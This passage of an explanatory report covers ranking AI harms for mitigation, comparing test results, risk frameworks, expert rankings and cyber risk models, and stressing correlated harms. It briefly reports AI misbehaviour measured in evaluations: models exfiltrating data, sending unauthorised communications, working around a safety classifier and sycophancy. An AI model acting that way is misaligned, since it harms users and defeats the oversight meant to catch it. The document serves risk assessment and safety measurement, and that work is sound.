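# Ranking AI harms for mitigation: combining scenario evaluations and accounting for correlated harms

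## The task, its terms and a worked case

Ranking AI harms for mitigation means ordering the ways an AI system could cause harm, so that whoever is responsible for the system knows what to fix first. The order matters because resources are limited. A company with one safety team, for example, cannot fix everything in one quarter. The ranking is based mostly on test results. Developers and outside evaluators usually assess one *hazard scenario* at a time. A hazard scenario is a description of how the system could lead to harm, specific enough to test or estimate, such as an assistant leaking a customer's files. A *per-scenario evaluation* is a test or estimate for one such scenario on its own. A *mitigation* is an action that lowers the probability or severity of harm in one or more scenarios.

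An *aggregation rule* is a formula or procedure that combines separate evaluation results into a score or ranking. Simple rules don't account for whether harms occur together. The central question of the subject is when that omission changes which harm to fix first.

### Why separate test results do not give an order

The first difficulty is that evaluations report results in different units. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with one of the company's models, gives a 3.0% rate of misaligned outcomes in workplace tasks, an 8.5% estimated chance that an attacker gets through within 15 attempts, and a score of 64.7 out of 100 on a health benchmark. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would be about 0.6% per attempt. The same result can therefore look more than ten times larger or smaller depending on whether a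 trial is one attempt or all 15.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on different scales, with no conversion rate between them. It gives the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as a verbal level ("low rather than very low"). For chemical and biological weapons, it reports that the model has reached one capability threshold but not a higher one. It gives a frequency for episodes such as working around a safety classifier, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Ranking these results from worst to least bad would require a good deal of outside information.

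One thing a failure rate leaves out is exposure, the number of occasions on which a failure could happen. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how chat models respond to US teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, two of the models had the same failure rate, with 12.5% of replies falling below the standard for a good response. One model had an estimated 59% of the platform share and the other 3%. After multiplying by estimated use, severity and how far the replies fell short, the researchers found that the first model's potential-harm burden was about 14 times the second's. The burden is an index for comparison, not a count of injured people, and it rests on rough proxies for who uses which model.

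Benchmarks omit severity even more often. The same researchers reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail proportions, which count a rude reply and a wiped archive equally. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use.

Harms can also be correlated, which their separate rates don't measure. In OpenAI's workplace tests, with the default instructions that tell the model when to ask for approval, the rate was 4.5% for data exfiltration and 1.4% for unauthorised external communication. Those rates could be the same whether one weakness in the model caused both failures or two unrelated weaknesses did. Measuring each rate more accurately would not distinguish between these cases, because that requires data on the two failures together.

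In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat a capability score as an input to a risk model. The model must then trace the steps from hazard to harm and estimate how likely and how severe each path is. They also reject simply adding up the failure probabilities of individual components, because the components interact and safety is a property of the whole system.

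### Ranking models, hazards or mitigations

People use "risk ranking" for at least three different lists, and a good answer to one can be useless for another.

AILuminate, the test behind MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, helps buyers choose between chat models by grading them overall and on each of a dozen hazards. "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference system, which is a composite of two small open-weight models. "Poor" means more than three times as many. A "Fair" on privacy and a "Very Good" on weapons show how a model compares with that reference on each hazard, but not which violation does more damage, so the worst grade doesn't necessarily identify the hazard to fix first. The grades also depend on how people use the model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very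 Good" under standard use, but every model performed worse under deliberate attack.

In the largest recent ranking of AI hazards, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three anonymous rounds. The experts could revise their ratings after seeing the other answers. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this difference may not be real. Still, it shows how two hazards can have the same average severity but different chances of catastrophe, so whoever ranks them has to decide which measure to use.

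Two of the study's top categories also overlap in content. An AI that helps synthesise a bioweapon could be classified under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. This overlap can lead to counting one harm twice, which needs to be distinguished from correlation, where two distinct harms tend to occur together.

A budget holder ultimately needs a ranking of mitigations by how much harm each removes for its cost. Saeri and colleagues come close to this when they ask the experts to imagine that "pragmatic mitigations" are in place. The number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe then falls from 18 to five. But the scenario treats the mitigations as a package, so it does not show which to fund first. A ranking of hazards cannot replace a ranking of mitigations, because the top-ranked hazard may not have the most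 cost-effective mitigation.

In practice, developers often rank risks by criteria that don't measure harm, though these criteria may make commercial sense. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 developers of agentic AI products, software that carries out tasks with some independence. Some considered whether a risk would stop the agent from doing its job. Nine went by client concerns or current business priorities, and one had put off addressing the risk of exploiting users' trust because it belonged later on the road map.

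### An invented case

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A vendor supplies one AI assistant to 1,000 customer organisations. A *deployment* is one organisation's installation or use of an AI system, so this case has 1,000 deployments, all running the same model. The assistant answers questions about accounts and can read, send and delete files.

The vendor worries about three scenarios. In A, the assistant gives wrong account advice; in B, it leaks data; and in C, it carries out a faulty bulk deletion. Unlike A, B and C both pass through the same permission layer, the software that checks which data the assistant may read and which actions it may carry out.

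| Invented scenario | Chance per deployment per year | Harm per event | Average events per year, all deployments | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong account advice | 5% | $20,000 | 50 | $1.0m |
| B: data leak | 1% | $80,000 | 10 | $0.8m |
| C: faulty bulk deletion | 1% | $60,000 | 10 | $0.6m |

Three assumptions simplify the arithmetic: each scenario happens at most once a year at a given customer, its cost never varies, and every harm is measured in dollars, even harms that money measures badly.

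Real evaluations do not report results in this form. OpenAI's workplace tests measure harms similar to those in rows B and C, with rates of 4.5% for data exfiltration and 0.0% for destructive action under the default instructions. But OpenAI deliberately made those tasks adversarial, so the results are rates per difficult task and do not measure the chance per customer per year. A zero in testing also does not mean that the yearly chance is zero, and OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

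### The terms, with numbers

*Probability* is the chance that something happens to a stated unit in a stated period, and a percentage means little without both. Scenario A has a probability of 5% per deployment per year, which averages 50 events a year over 1,000 deployments.

*Expected harm* is the average harm over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For B, it is 1% of $80,000, or $800 a year, for one customer and $0.8m a year for 1,000 customers. The name is slightly misleading, because each customer loses either nothing or $80,000, not $800.

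The *standard deviation* (SD) measures that spread as the typical distance between outcomes and their average. For an event with probability *p* and a fixed cost *L*, the SD is *L* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)). B at one customer therefore has an SD of about $7,960, roughly ten times its expected harm.

*Independence* means that one event leaves the chance of another unchanged. If two independent events each have a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the chance that both happen that year is 0.01%. Analysts often assume independence because it makes the calculation easy, but the assumption can fail. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing attacks on a defended system. Attackers learn, so the failure of the first 100 attempts shapes the next one. An analyst who treats the attacks as independent will underestimate the chance that somebody eventually gets in.

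*Correlation* measures how strongly two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for independent events. Suppose the two 1% events happen together in 0.5% of years instead of 0.01%. Their correlation is then (0.005 − 0.0001) / (0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.49. *Correlated harms* occur together more often than they would if independent.

A *common cause* is one fault, event or actor that produces harm in several deployments or scenarios. Suppose each of the two events has a 0.5% chance per year of happening by itself, and a bad software update, also with a 0.5% chance, triggers both. Each event still happens in about 1% of years, but both now happen together in about 0.5%. A common cause can therefore produce a correlation like the one above. Someone who recorded only one of the events could not detect it, because that event would be no more frequent than before.

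*Tail risk* is the risk of rare outcomes with very large total harm. One way to measure it is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average harm in a stated share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%. CVaR comes from finance and builds on an older measure, value at risk, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) define as the lowest amount that losses will stay within at a chosen probability. For example, if a $10m harm has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and there is otherwise no harm, the expected annual harm is $50,000. The value at risk at 99% is zero, because 99.5% of years have no harm. The CVaR for the worst 1% of years is $5m, because the $10m harm happens in half of them.

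### Across deployments and between scenarios

"Correlated AI risk" can mean two things, and they call for different evidence.

One form of correlated harm is the same harm striking many deployments at once, which worries insurers. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports the view of Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring agent, but not an upstream failure that produces a thousand losses together. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a similar warning from a reinsurance broker that flaws in widely used models could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries. Both are concerns voiced by people in the insurance trade, not measurements.

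*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents in a single system that run on the same base model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like confirmation. Copies of one assistant at different customers share this weakness, so they could plausibly fail together too. Models from different vendors may also fail together. In the financial-market experiments of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated failures than two weaker models from the same company. It is still unclear whether this holds in other settings.

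The other meaning is correlation between different scenarios. For example, a single fault in the permission layer could cause both a leak and a deletion at one customer.

Either kind of correlation can occur without the other. In the invented case, a wrong fact in the model could produce bad account advice at hundreds of customers while the permission layer works correctly. A customer who sets its own permissions carelessly could suffer a leak and a deletion in the same week, with no effect on the other 999. A faulty permission update that the vendor ships to every customer could produce both kinds at once.

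Ranking the three scenarios by expected harm gives the order A, B, C. Each scenario's expected harm is calculated by multiplying its chance, its cost and the number of customers. This doesn't account for the permission layer or the fact that all the customers run the same model. If the vendor has all the inputs right, what would have to be true about how the harms occur together, or about which losses the vendor most needs to avoid, for this order to be wrong?

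## What risk frameworks require when AI risks are ranked

Standards bodies, regulators, AI companies and researchers have all published frameworks for managing AI risk. Most start from how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Some then rank risks by priority, while others only set a limit that each risk must stay under. They also differ in whether and how they combine separate risks. They give much less attention to correlation between risks than to probability and severity.

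### Estimating one risk at a time

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and is now revising it. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Multiplying the two would give expected harm, but NIST doesn't prescribe a formula.

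NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. During mapping, organisations identify the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. The vendor in the invented case would use this step to fill in the table one row at a time. Organisations also map risks for every component of the system, including third-party software, so the vendor might notice that leaks and deletions both pass through the permission layer, but no step connects that observation to the estimates of likelihood and magnitude.

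The EU's requirements are more detailed and apply to far fewer organisations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. It deals with "systemic risks", which are specific to highly capable models and can spread widely. Every signatory must assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

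For each risk, the provider develops scenarios, models the pathways that could lead to harm, and estimates probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges of percentages and euros. This flexibility makes sense when there is little evidence, but a provider could comply while estimating one risk in words and another in euros, and then have no way to compare them.

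*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a common scale. Probabilistic risk assessment is an established method in nuclear power and aerospace. Engineers trace the sequences of events that could end in an accident, then estimate how likely and how damaging each sequence is. The AI version is a spreadsheet workbook that was in initial user testing when the researchers described it.

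An assessor using the workbook goes through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, and of the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor writes scenarios as chains of cause and effect. The assessor then gives each scenario a severity level from 1 (marginal) to 6 (globally catastrophic), and a likelihood level from 0 to 8 for harm of that severity within a stated period. The top likelihood level covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. A table converts each of the 54 combinations into a risk level from 0 to 9.

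To estimate likelihood, the assessor breaks a scenario into steps. For misuse, the calculation could be:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With made-up values of 50%, 10% and 20%, the scenario has a 1% chance. Each step's probability depends on the step before it, so the method accounts for dependence within one scenario.

Broad bands are reasonable for unprecedented events, where a guess to the nearest factor of ten may be the best anyone can do, but they are less useful for ordinary product failures. In the invented case, wrong advice has a 5% chance per customer and a data leak has a 1% chance. If the second-highest band covers odds from 1:10 to 1:100, both harms belong in it, and the vendor would lose what it already knew, that wrong advice is five times as likely as a leak.

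### Priorities and limits

NIST says organisations should prioritise the treatment of risks by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". An organisation can therefore treat a smaller risk first if doing so takes fewer resources. But NIST doesn't explain how to weigh the three considerations, so two vendors with identical figures could defend different orders. The vendor then chooses whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk.

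NIST also says measurement should begin "with the most significant AI risks". This is somewhat circular, since an organisation needs a rough ranking before it has the results that would justify one. Starting with the risks that look worst is sensible when testing is expensive, but a risk that looks minor at first may never get the testing that would raise its rank. As a partial safeguard, NIST tells organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. It also cautions that failing to measure a risk properly doesn't imply that the risk is either high or low.

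Some risks are too serious to be ranked alongside others for mitigation. Where severe harms are already occurring, for example, or catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment until they can manage the risk. Otherwise, it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, comes closer to a formula. According to Saeri and colleagues, it advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Under this rule, if the vendor in the invented case had $240,000 to spend, it would put $100,000 towards wrong advice, $80,000 towards leaks and $60,000 towards deletions. That split doesn't account for how much harm each dollar prevents. It also budgets for leaks and deletions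 separately, although one repair to the permission layer might reduce both. ISO/IEC 23894, a related standard for AI, may not help much with the arithmetic, because Wisakanto and colleagues describe both it and NIST's framework as focused mainly on organisational processes and controls.

The EU code requires providers to set limits for risks instead of ranking them. Under Measure 4.1, a provider must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. For risks outside the four mandatory ones, the provider can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The provider then decides whether each risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities or users who get around its safeguards.

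The provider must reduce every unacceptable risk, whatever its rank, and repeat the whole assessment before going ahead. Among acceptable risks, the limits provide no basis for choosing which to spend money on next. Repeating the assessment also helps when risks share a cause, because if one safeguard has reduced several risks, the new estimates should reflect all of those reductions.

AI companies also rely on thresholds in their own policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Broadly, a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities and strengthens its safeguards when the model reaches a predefined level. Anthropic's system card, for example, includes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

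Wisakanto and colleagues reviewed policies that the three companies published in 2023 and 2024. They argued that the risk categories were too coarse and that the policies did not account for interactions among capabilities and between AI systems. They were also arguing for their own method. All three companies have since revised their policies, so the criticism may not apply as well to the current versions.

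Any policy that checks domains only one at a time can miss a model that stays below every separate threshold but is dangerous because of how its capabilities and access combine. For example, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system could together allow an AI to plan attacks that it could not plan with only two of the three.

### A ranking by expert judgement

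In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts supplied all the numbers for the ranking. The study used the Delphi method, which consists of anonymous rounds with feedback. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds in late 2025. They rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of qualified experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

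For each risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, depending on how likely each level seemed over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. This is more informative than a single score, because an expert can express the view that a risk will probably do moderate harm but has a small chance of doing enormous harm. The five risks with the highest average severity, assuming no additional mitigation, were:

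| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm within five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Even the highest and lowest percentages in the table have overlapping intervals, so these results are weak grounds for funding the first-ranked risk ahead of the third. The intervals describe uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so they would not reveal an error that most of the experts shared. The researchers caution that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

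The order of the risks also depended on the question asked. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, more than picked any other risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this measure but only 20th by severity, possibly because everyone could choose from all 24 risks for this question, including those outside their field.

Mitigation also changed the order. In the experts' estimates with "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points to 7%, below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Such a large drop could be a reason to act on competitive dynamics early. But the researchers warn that risks with high starting estimates have more room to fall, and they didn't ask what any particular mitigation would cost.

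### Sums, maximums and overall verdicts

NIST tells organisations to document the "negative residual risks" that remain for customers and users, defined as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Before any mitigation, the sum for the invented vendor is $2.4m a year. Expected harms can be added whether or not they are correlated, as long as no two rows count the same damage. But the total is a poor guide to how bad a single year could get. An average of $2.4m could come from similar losses every year, or from many years with little or no loss and one with a very large loss. A vendor that could absorb $2.4m every year might not survive the very large loss.

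Under the EU code, a provider must decide whether "each identified systemic risk" is acceptable and whether "the overall systemic risk" is. The European Commission's text gives no formula for the overall judgement. The provider applies its criteria to the individual risks, then must explain and justify how this makes the overall risk acceptable.

The overall risk can be unacceptable even when each scenario is acceptable on its own. In the invented case, one customer has a 1% chance of a leak and a 1% chance of a faulty deletion each year. If the customer would tolerate a 1.5% chance of having any such incident, each scenario passes on its own. But if the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1.99%, which is too high. If they always happen together, the chance is 1%, which is acceptable, but every incident then involves both harms and costs $140,000. Whether the overall risk is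 acceptable depends on how the harms occur together and on which outcome the customer most wants to avoid.

Wisakanto and colleagues' rule is to take the maximum. Their report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios for each group of system characteristics, and the highest level in the whole assessment. They chose the maximum because an average would let many minor risks dilute a severe one. The card also groups scenarios under six kinds of societal damage, including critical infrastructure failures and governance breakdowns, because they think a single score hides too much.

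The maximum draws attention to the worst scenario but is much less useful for showing progress. A system with ten scenarios at level 6 gets the same headline result as a system with one, so fixing nine of the ten would not change the result. A careful reader could see the improvement in a separate table, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. Neither output would show whether the ten scenarios had one cause or ten, which could affect how many repairs are needed.

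Maximums also tend to rise as a team considers more scenarios, so a thorough assessment can make a system look worse than a hasty one would. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method takes the highest estimate, which raises the result further. The workbook records which version of the procedure a team used, and anyone comparing two systems would need to check this first.

### What the frameworks say about correlated harms

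NIST says that "AI risks should not be considered in isolation". In context, this means that companies should manage AI risks alongside others, such as cybersecurity and privacy, not that they should look for correlation between harms. NIST also notes that a developer often doesn't know how customers will use its system, and it calls for contingency plans in case a high-risk third-party AI system fails. A customer of the invented vendor could use such a plan to cope with a faulty update, but the plan wouldn't help the vendor estimate how likely that update is to hit all 1,000 customers together.

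The EU code comes closer to addressing correlated harms. When providers identify systemic risks, they consider whether a risk is "compounding or cascading", meaning that it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions, and whether a small number of events can cause disproportionate harm. They must take this information into account when they estimate each risk. But the code doesn't require them to estimate the probability that two risks will materialise together, so a provider could identify a possible cascade and still produce only separate estimates.

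The serious incident reports that the code requires could eventually supply some of the missing data. Providers must report the chain of events that led to an incident, a root cause analysis, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses. Enough of these reports could show that incidents in different categories came from the same fault.

In the workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues, analyzing interactions is optional and meant for deeper assessments. Assessors examine pairs of system characteristics for harms that neither would cause alone. They can also consider how harm spreads, including by what the researchers call correlation. In their example, a biased diagnostic system disadvantages the same group of patients at many healthcare providers because the providers have adopted similar models. When assessors find an interaction, they add it as a new scenario with its own severity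 and likelihood.

For the invented vendor, the new scenario could be a faulty permission update. If it caused a leak and a deletion at every customer, the harm would be 1,000 × ($80,000 + $60,000), or $140m. None of the three original rows contains a loss that large, so adding the scenario would be an improvement. But adding its expected harm to that of the original rows might count some losses twice, because the 1% rates for leaks and deletions might already include those caused by bad updates.

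Adding scenarios also relies on someone thinking of them, and some correlations are easy to miss. Suppose two misuse scenarios like the one calculated earlier each have a 1% chance, and both require the same capability, which has a 50% chance of existing. Each scenario then has a 2% chance if the capability exists and can't happen otherwise. Even if the scenarios are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both happen is 50% × 2% × 2%, or 0.02%, twice what it would be if they were independent. Both 1% estimates would be correct, but the correlation couldn't be detected from them.

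Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others, could represent such shared steps. They leave standard methods for building these networks to future work. They also say that one of the field's most important needs is better ways to model correlated failures across multiple AI systems.

The expert study has the same gap. The experts rated the 24 risks separately and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. At the other extreme, if every other catastrophe could happen only alongside the most likely one, the chance would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high overall probability from the separate ones, because they did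 not assess the joint probability and the outcomes are "likely correlated".

They also point out that a single AI model can enable cyberattacks, spread disinformation and speed up weapons development. A safeguard on the model itself could reduce several risks on the list at once. A ranking of separate risks splits that benefit across several rows, so a safeguard that is the best choice overall might not look like the best choice for any one risk.

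## Turning test results into comparable estimates of harm

To turn a failure rate on test prompts into an estimate of harm, an analyst has to add what it leaves out, including exposure and severity. One way is to multiply these together:

Expected harm per year = exposures per year × chance that the situation arises × failure rate in that situation × chance that a failure leads to harm × severity

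In the invented case, scenario B (a data leak) has a 1% chance per customer per year. The vendor could have reached that figure from these inputs, which are also invented:

| Step | Input | Result per customer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the assistant | 20,000 | 20,000 requests |
| Chance that a request touches data the user may not see | 0.5% | 100 situations |
| Chance that the assistant reveals the data (the failure rate) | 2% | 2 failures |
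| Chance that a failure leads to harm | 0.5% | 0.01 harmful leaks |
| Severity | $80,000 | $800 expected harm |

An average of 0.01 harmful leaks a year is very close to a 1% chance of one. Over 1,000 customers, the expected harm is $0.8m.

Only the 2% comes from a safety test. The vendor could get the first two inputs from its usage logs, but the chance that a failure leads to harm is much harder to estimate, because customers are likely to report leaks that caused trouble and may never notice the others.

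An error in any input changes the estimate by the same factor. If 5% of failures led to harm instead of 0.5%, scenario B's expected harm would be about $8m, far above the $1m for wrong account advice. Raising any one of B's inputs by just over 25% would put B first. Ordinary sampling error can be larger than that. If the 2% failure rate came from four failures in 200 test prompts, the 95% interval would run from about 0.5% to 5%, and B's expected harm from about $0.2m to $2m.

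The failure rate also has to be measured on the same kind of situation it is applied to. If the test prompts were all deliberately difficult, as in OpenAI's workplace tests, the 2% would apply only to difficult requests. If a tenth of the 100 situations were that difficult, and the assistant handled the rest correctly, the expected harm per customer would be $80. Applying the 2% to all 100 situations would overstate that harm tenfold.

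### Measuring very rare failures

Low failure rates are hard to measure, but they matter when a system is widely used. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use will happen about 100 times in 100 million uses. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

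Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Most safety tests sample only one or a few answers per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times each. With one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The order of two models also reversed after about 1,000 samples per request, so a ranking based on single answers could have favoured the wrong one.

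The 74% includes requests that produced one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so it is not a failure rate per use. To estimate the chance of a harmful answer per try without so much sampling, the researchers used importance sampling. They made a less safe version of each model by altering its internal activity as it wrote. This version gives harmful answers more often, so a small sample contains plenty of them. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

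For example, suppose the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.001 of a failure. If the answer appears 50 times in 500 samples from the altered model, the estimated failure rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times instead would give a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

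Angell and colleagues found that these estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, while needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, with the largest gains where failures were rarest.

The evidence is weaker for extremely rare failures because the ordinary samples used to check the estimates become unreliable. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. One of the study's estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too small for 10,000 samples to confirm or refute.

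The chance of a harmful answer depended heavily on how a request was worded. The researchers had another AI model rewrite the requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3-in-10-million chance of giving a harmful answer. With the worst rewording, the chance was 28%. If users chose each of the 25 rewordings equally often, the average chance would be at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A failure rate measured on one prompt, however precisely, can therefore be a poor estimate of the failure rate in use.

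Testing many wordings helps estimate the risk that new requests will exceed a given failure probability. If a share *s* of requests exceeds that limit, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests does is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. When *s* is 1%, 500 new requests will almost certainly include at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated this risk from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and the estimate closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides. Real users may also ask about things that the evaluation didn't cover.

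The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the invented vendor buys its model from another company, it would probably have to ask that company to run the analysis. The study covers single answers from small models, whereas the vendor's assistant reads and deletes files over many steps.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

When the harm comes from misuse, much of the causal chain lies outside the AI system, so the analyst has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how good the victims' defences are. The fullest published attempt comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

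The first step is to choose scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack, which can produce hundreds of scenarios, then removed those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to be affected by AI. They kept nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's top cyber unit.

The second step is to break each scenario into factors:

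Expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

Because the factors are multiplied, small increases in several of them can greatly increase the total. Suppose 200 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1m in damage. The total is $100m a year. If AI raised every factor by half, it would be about $506m. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as gaining entry and moving through a network. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so they multiplied the stages' probabilities, each conditional on success at the stage before.

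Third, they estimated the damage without AI, using past incidents and published statistics, and had a cybersecurity expert review each scenario. To test one reviewer, they secretly replaced three of 12 probabilities with false ones, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging because it suggests that this reviewer could spot wrong values, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

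The fourth step is to choose measurable indicators of what an AI system can do. The researchers considered more than 20 benchmarks and selected two: Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. Neither measures social engineering (manipulating people into giving attackers access), although some scenarios depend on it.

Fifth, experts estimated how AI would change each factor. They assumed that a given benchmark task was the hardest one the attackers' AI could reliably do. They then estimated, for instance, the chance that a criminal group with this AI would get into a small company's network. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After a group discussion, they could revise their answers.

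SaferAI did this with human experts for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. It approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each expert had up to 50 sets of estimates to make, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. Doing the same for all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000 and taken 72 weeks if the panels ran one after another.

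For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They compared its answers with the humans' on the ransomware scenario. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

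An analyst who used human estimates for one scenario and AI estimates for another could rank the first higher simply because of who made the estimates. Using AI estimates for every scenario would avoid this problem only if they were too low by a similar factor in each, and SaferAI has human estimates to compare them with for just one scenario.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) provides more favourable evidence for using AI models as a panel. In one comparison, the models' estimates were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' estimates were to each other. The models also took minutes instead of months. But agreement between panels doesn't show that either is accurate, and the SaferAI study has no real-world outcomes to check its experts' estimates against.

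The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from the range that an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a range of possible values for expected annual damage. Most of the models treat the factors as independent once the scenario and the AI's capability are fixed.

This can give a very different answer from multiplying the best guesses. For quantities such as cost, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is:

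(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the invented vendor thinks a leak most likely costs $80,000, but could cost anything from $20,000 to $500,000. The average cost is then $140,000. With a 1% chance per customer, scenario B's expected harm becomes $1.4m, more than scenario A's $1m, even though the most likely cost hasn't changed.

### What the cyber models found

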